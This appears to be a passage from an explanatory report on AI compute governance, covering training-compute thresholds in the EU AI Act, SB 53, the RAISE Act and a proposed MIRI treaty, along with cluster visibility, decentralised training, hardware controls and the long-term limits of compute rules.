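- Whoever holds a chip can deny others the use of it, and a cloud company can cut off a customer.
- Regulators can count chips and measure their speed, memory and links.
- The supply chain depends on a few companies. TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces.

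They also explain why rules on finished models would not be enough. Running a copy of a model takes far less hardware than training it, and thieves can steal the parameters, so regulators would struggle to find every copy. Kimi K3.1 Pro supports this part of the argument because it fits on three A100 servers.

### Which rules depend on it

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk. Its developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act doesn't ban models above the threshold, and a developer can argue that its model should be exempt. The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing a systemic risk.

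California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set their threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute. They require developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to report safety incidents. A 2023 US executive order also required reports on training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but the Trump administration revoked it in January 2025.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) go much further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want a coalition led by the United States and China to ban all training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors would monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and nobody could use more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further. Any cluster with more computing speed than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored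 facility. They accept that the political will for this does not exist yet.

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Models estimated to exceed it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | GPT-4, Llama 3.1 405B | duties apply since August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Grok 3, Grok 4 | in force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Grok 3, Grok 4 | takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | DeepSeek-V3 and all of the above | proposal only |

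### How visible is a run at each threshold?

Suppose a developer trains a model on one site for 100 days at 40% utilisation. Scaling down the earlier figures for a run of Grok 4's size gives the cluster that each threshold implies:

| Training compute (FLOP) | H100s needed | Power with H100s | Power with V100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 41 MW | 140 MW |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 4 MW | 14 MW |
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.4 MW | 1.4 MW |

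A site that could train a model at the American threshold is easy to spot. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues described the largest AI clusters as using up to dozens of megawatts, as much power as tens of thousands of American homes use. Colossus now draws over 300 megawatts, so the leading developers' sites have become easier to spot. A site training a model at 10²⁴ FLOP uses too little power to stand out, so Scher and colleagues' proposal relies more on tracking chips than on finding buildings.

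A frontier training run on a single site is easier to detect if it uses older chips. The same run needs about eight times as many V100s as H100s and more than three times the power, so anyone who uses old chips because new ones are restricted needs a much larger building. Training for longer reduces the power needed, but even the 15-month run on 100,000 A100s described earlier would use about 80 megawatts. Spreading the chips over many sites makes each site less conspicuous, though the owner still has to buy, power and maintain the same number of chips.

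Sastry and colleagues point out that some datacentres could be underground or inside other industrial buildings, and that most also do work unrelated to AI. Regulators can't distinguish a training run from a weather simulation by satellite, so even after they find a datacentre, they need reports from its owner or access to the site.

### Denying, counting and supplying chips

The export controls are the main test of whether governments can deny access to chips. They have probably slowed Chinese developers but haven't stopped them from training large models. A government has less control over a chip once it is sold, because the owner can resell it, and millions are already in use. Access to rented chips is easier to cut off because the cloud company keeps the chips.

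Restricting chips also doesn't stop people from getting finished models. Prime Intellect and Cursor both started from parameters that other companies had published. Scher and colleagues' limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training addresses this. The limit is strict, since the cluster that Prime Intellect used for INTELLECT-3 could have done about eight times that much computation in the two months the work took.

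Counting chips is easier than counting the operations in a training run, as the uncertain total for LongCat-2.0 shows. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that regulators in the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' own figures, and none has set up an independent technical way to check them.

Chip design has become less concentrated. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of datacentre GPU design at over 90%, but Anthropic now trains Claude on chips from three companies. Manufacturing matters more than design, and China is the main uncertainty there. If Chinese factories stop needing foreign parts, that would weaken the export controls more than it would weaken an agreement that included China, because the Chinese government could monitor the factories itself.

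### Better methods and fixed thresholds

If better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year, a capability that first took 10²⁶ FLOP falls below the EU's threshold after

ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1 years.

With a sixfold reduction, it takes about 1.3 years. Meanwhile, leading developers' training runs keep growing, so more models exceed 10²⁵ FLOP each year, including many well behind the frontier. Over time, a fixed threshold therefore covers too many models to single out the leading ones, and it misses models that reach a particular dangerous capability with less compute.

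Moving the threshold can solve only one of these problems. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's figure to 10²⁶ FLOP and review it regularly. This would keep the Act focused on the leading developers, but it would also exempt new models that are far more capable than GPT-4 and took no more compute to train. The Act allows the Commission to change the threshold but sets no formula for doing so.

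Scher and colleagues want to keep control of a fixed level of capability, which means lowering the limits. With a threefold yearly reduction, the size of cluster that inspectors have to monitor must also shrink threefold each year. Starting from 16 H100-equivalents, after three years it would be

16 / 3³ ≈ 0.6 H100-equivalents.

A year later, it would be roughly the speed of a top gaming card. The MIRI team doubts that anyone could monitor home computers and thinks it would be wrong to try.

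To deal with this, they would also restrict research into better training methods, though they admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They also worry about sudden advances, and cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. They think the restrictions could work because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence to enforce this. But the precedents they mention, nuclear and chemical weapons, involve much narrower fields with fewer civilian uses. Restricting research is probably the hardest part of their proposal to put into practice.

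Training compute is also an incomplete measure of a model's capability. A model can improve its answers by reasoning for longer, which increases the compute used to run it but not to train it. A company can also train a large model for internal use and sell a smaller one that learned from it. Ansari reports that the researcher Sara Hooker considers fixed thresholds shortsighted because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly.

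### Many sites instead of one

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two developments that people often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation trains a model across several distant sites, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, many parties contribute computers and no central body is in charge. INTELLECT-1 is an example, although no project has yet managed without any central coordination.

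Distributed training by a large company barely weakens oversight, because the company is well known and each of its sites is still large. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that a government could track such a company's chip purchases wherever it installed the chips. Cloud companies also know which customers rent large amounts of compute, and the construction of long fibre links would be easy to notice.

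Decentralised training is harder to govern, and Kryś and colleagues describe two main problems. First, a customer could divide a run among several cloud companies so that none of them sees a job large enough to report. To detect this, the companies would have to share information about their customers. Second, if a network has no central coordinator, regulators have nobody they can order to stop a run or shut down a dangerous model.

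How soon this matters depends on the threshold. Covenant-72B, the largest internet run described earlier, used about half of the 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues would allow, a twentieth of the EU's threshold and a two-hundredth of California's. If the compute used in such runs grew fivefold a year from March 2026, they would reach the EU's threshold in early 2028 and California's in mid-2029. Frontier runs would probably be much larger by then too.

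Epoch AI concludes that regulators who focus on large datacentres will be unable to control models small enough to train on distributed networks. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) concludes from a simulation that a determined, well-funded developer could evade current and proposed compute rules by spreading out its hardware. Nobody has demonstrated this at the simulated scale.

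Kryś and colleagues still expect chip controls to matter. Low-communication training changes where the chips can be, but it doesn't reduce the number needed, and large companies can use the same methods on far more hardware. They also think decentralised training could let people contribute private data without handing it over, and make AI less dependent on a few companies. A ban would give up these benefits to prevent a kind of evasion that may never become common.

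### Building the rules into the hardware

Ansari reviews 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware and rates how close each is to practical use. Regulators could already use cloud companies' billing records, power readings and physical inspections. Software can also recognise AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. But that result assumes customers cooperate, and no one has systematically tested the software on customers who try to disguise their work.

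Checking a chip's location may soon be practical too. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Since no signal can travel faster than light, the delay sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. One estimate is that a system with several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

The tools that an international treaty would need most are the least developed. They include counters inside each chip that record how much training it has done, cryptographic proof that a model came from a declared training run, and switches that disable unlicensed chips. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip controls would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to reach enough chips, for a total of five and a half to eight years.

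Older chips are the biggest gap in this plan, because their owners can keep using them long after new chips come with these controls. If chips sold in 2026 stay useful for as long as A100s have, many without built-in controls will still be in use in 2032.

Political objections may be harder to overcome than the engineering problems. Countries that import chips have good reason to refuse ones that a foreign government could switch off. Ansari suggests aiming for chips that reveal when they have been tampered with, so that inspectors can detect cheating afterwards. Nuclear inspectors similarly detect violations and leave governments to decide how to respond.

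### Repairs that don't need new chips

One proposed fix is to limit a cluster's memory as well as its speed. Older chips often have a lot of memory for their speed, so a limit on speed alone is too loose for them. Rahman recommends this change, and Scher and colleagues' draft already includes a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, equal to 16 H100s.

Rahman expects the burden to be small, since ordinary workstations and single servers stay below the limit. But the limit would affect some people who only run models. The three A100 servers that can hold Kimi K3.1 Pro have 1,920 gigabytes of memory between them, so they would have to move to a monitored facility even if their owner never trained anything.

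A chip register would record each advanced chip from the factory until its owner scraps it. Ansari thinks this is manageable for new chips, because fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make advanced processors in 2023. Registering old chips would be harder. Estimates of the number of A100s differ so widely that anyone starting a register today would have to look for hundreds of thousands of chips that may not exist. Sastry and colleagues also warn that a register could leak commercial secrets or help an oppressive government decide who may use AI.

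Auditors could also use financial records to find large projects. Buying enough chips for a frontier run costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and auditors could compare a company's purchases with the clusters it has declared. This works best for private companies in open economies, because a government can hide spending in a secret budget. Another limit is that a purchase of chips for training looks much the same as one for serving customers.

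Rewards for whistleblowers would be cheap and work with chips already in use. A developer that spreads its hardware over many sites needs more people to install and maintain it, and any of them could report the developer. The US Senate has passed a bill that would reward people who report illegal chip exports, and Rahman suggests a similar programme for illegal training runs. Such a programme would help little against a foreign government, whose staff may have no safe way to report anything.

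Lawmakers can also regulate developers instead of individual training runs. SB 53 partly does this by reserving its strictest duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates, though it still uses training compute to decide who counts as a frontier developer. A company can divide a run among many sites more easily than it can hide its revenue. Rules for developers can also cover experiments and internal use of a model, whichever chips the company used. But they miss small companies that build on a published model, as well as governments and anyone working in secret, so they complement chip tracking but can't replace it.

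### How long can compute rules last?

Sastry and colleagues expect compute to become harder to govern each year, as training needs fewer operations, each operation gets cheaper and developers find it easier to spread a training run over several sites. Mueller, the most sceptical critic Ansari cites, regards AI compute as ordinary distributed computing. Governing it would therefore require control over computing infrastructure in general, which Mueller considers unrealistic. Ansari thinks frontier training could become hard to detect within a decade if distributed methods keep improving.

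The main reply is that the leading companies benefit from better methods too, so compute rules can cover the few companies that make the best models as long as more compute produces better models. The industry's plans for gigawatt sites support this, at least for the next few years. Mueller's objection is stronger against rules with low thresholds, which would affect ordinary businesses and universities. Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small-scale computing for this reason, but regulators who want to keep a fixed level of capability out of reach would eventually have to drop that exemption.

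How well compute rules can work therefore depends largely on whether the danger comes from having the world's best model or from reaching a certain level of capability. A model that can help make a biological weapon remains dangerous after newer models overtake it. Compute rules could delay the spread of such models, but probably couldn't prevent it.

Sastry and colleagues suggest that those with large, regulated clusters could develop defences before people with less hardware reach the same capabilities. For example, they could find and fix flaws in widely used software. Scher and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because some attacks may remain far cheaper than any defence against them.
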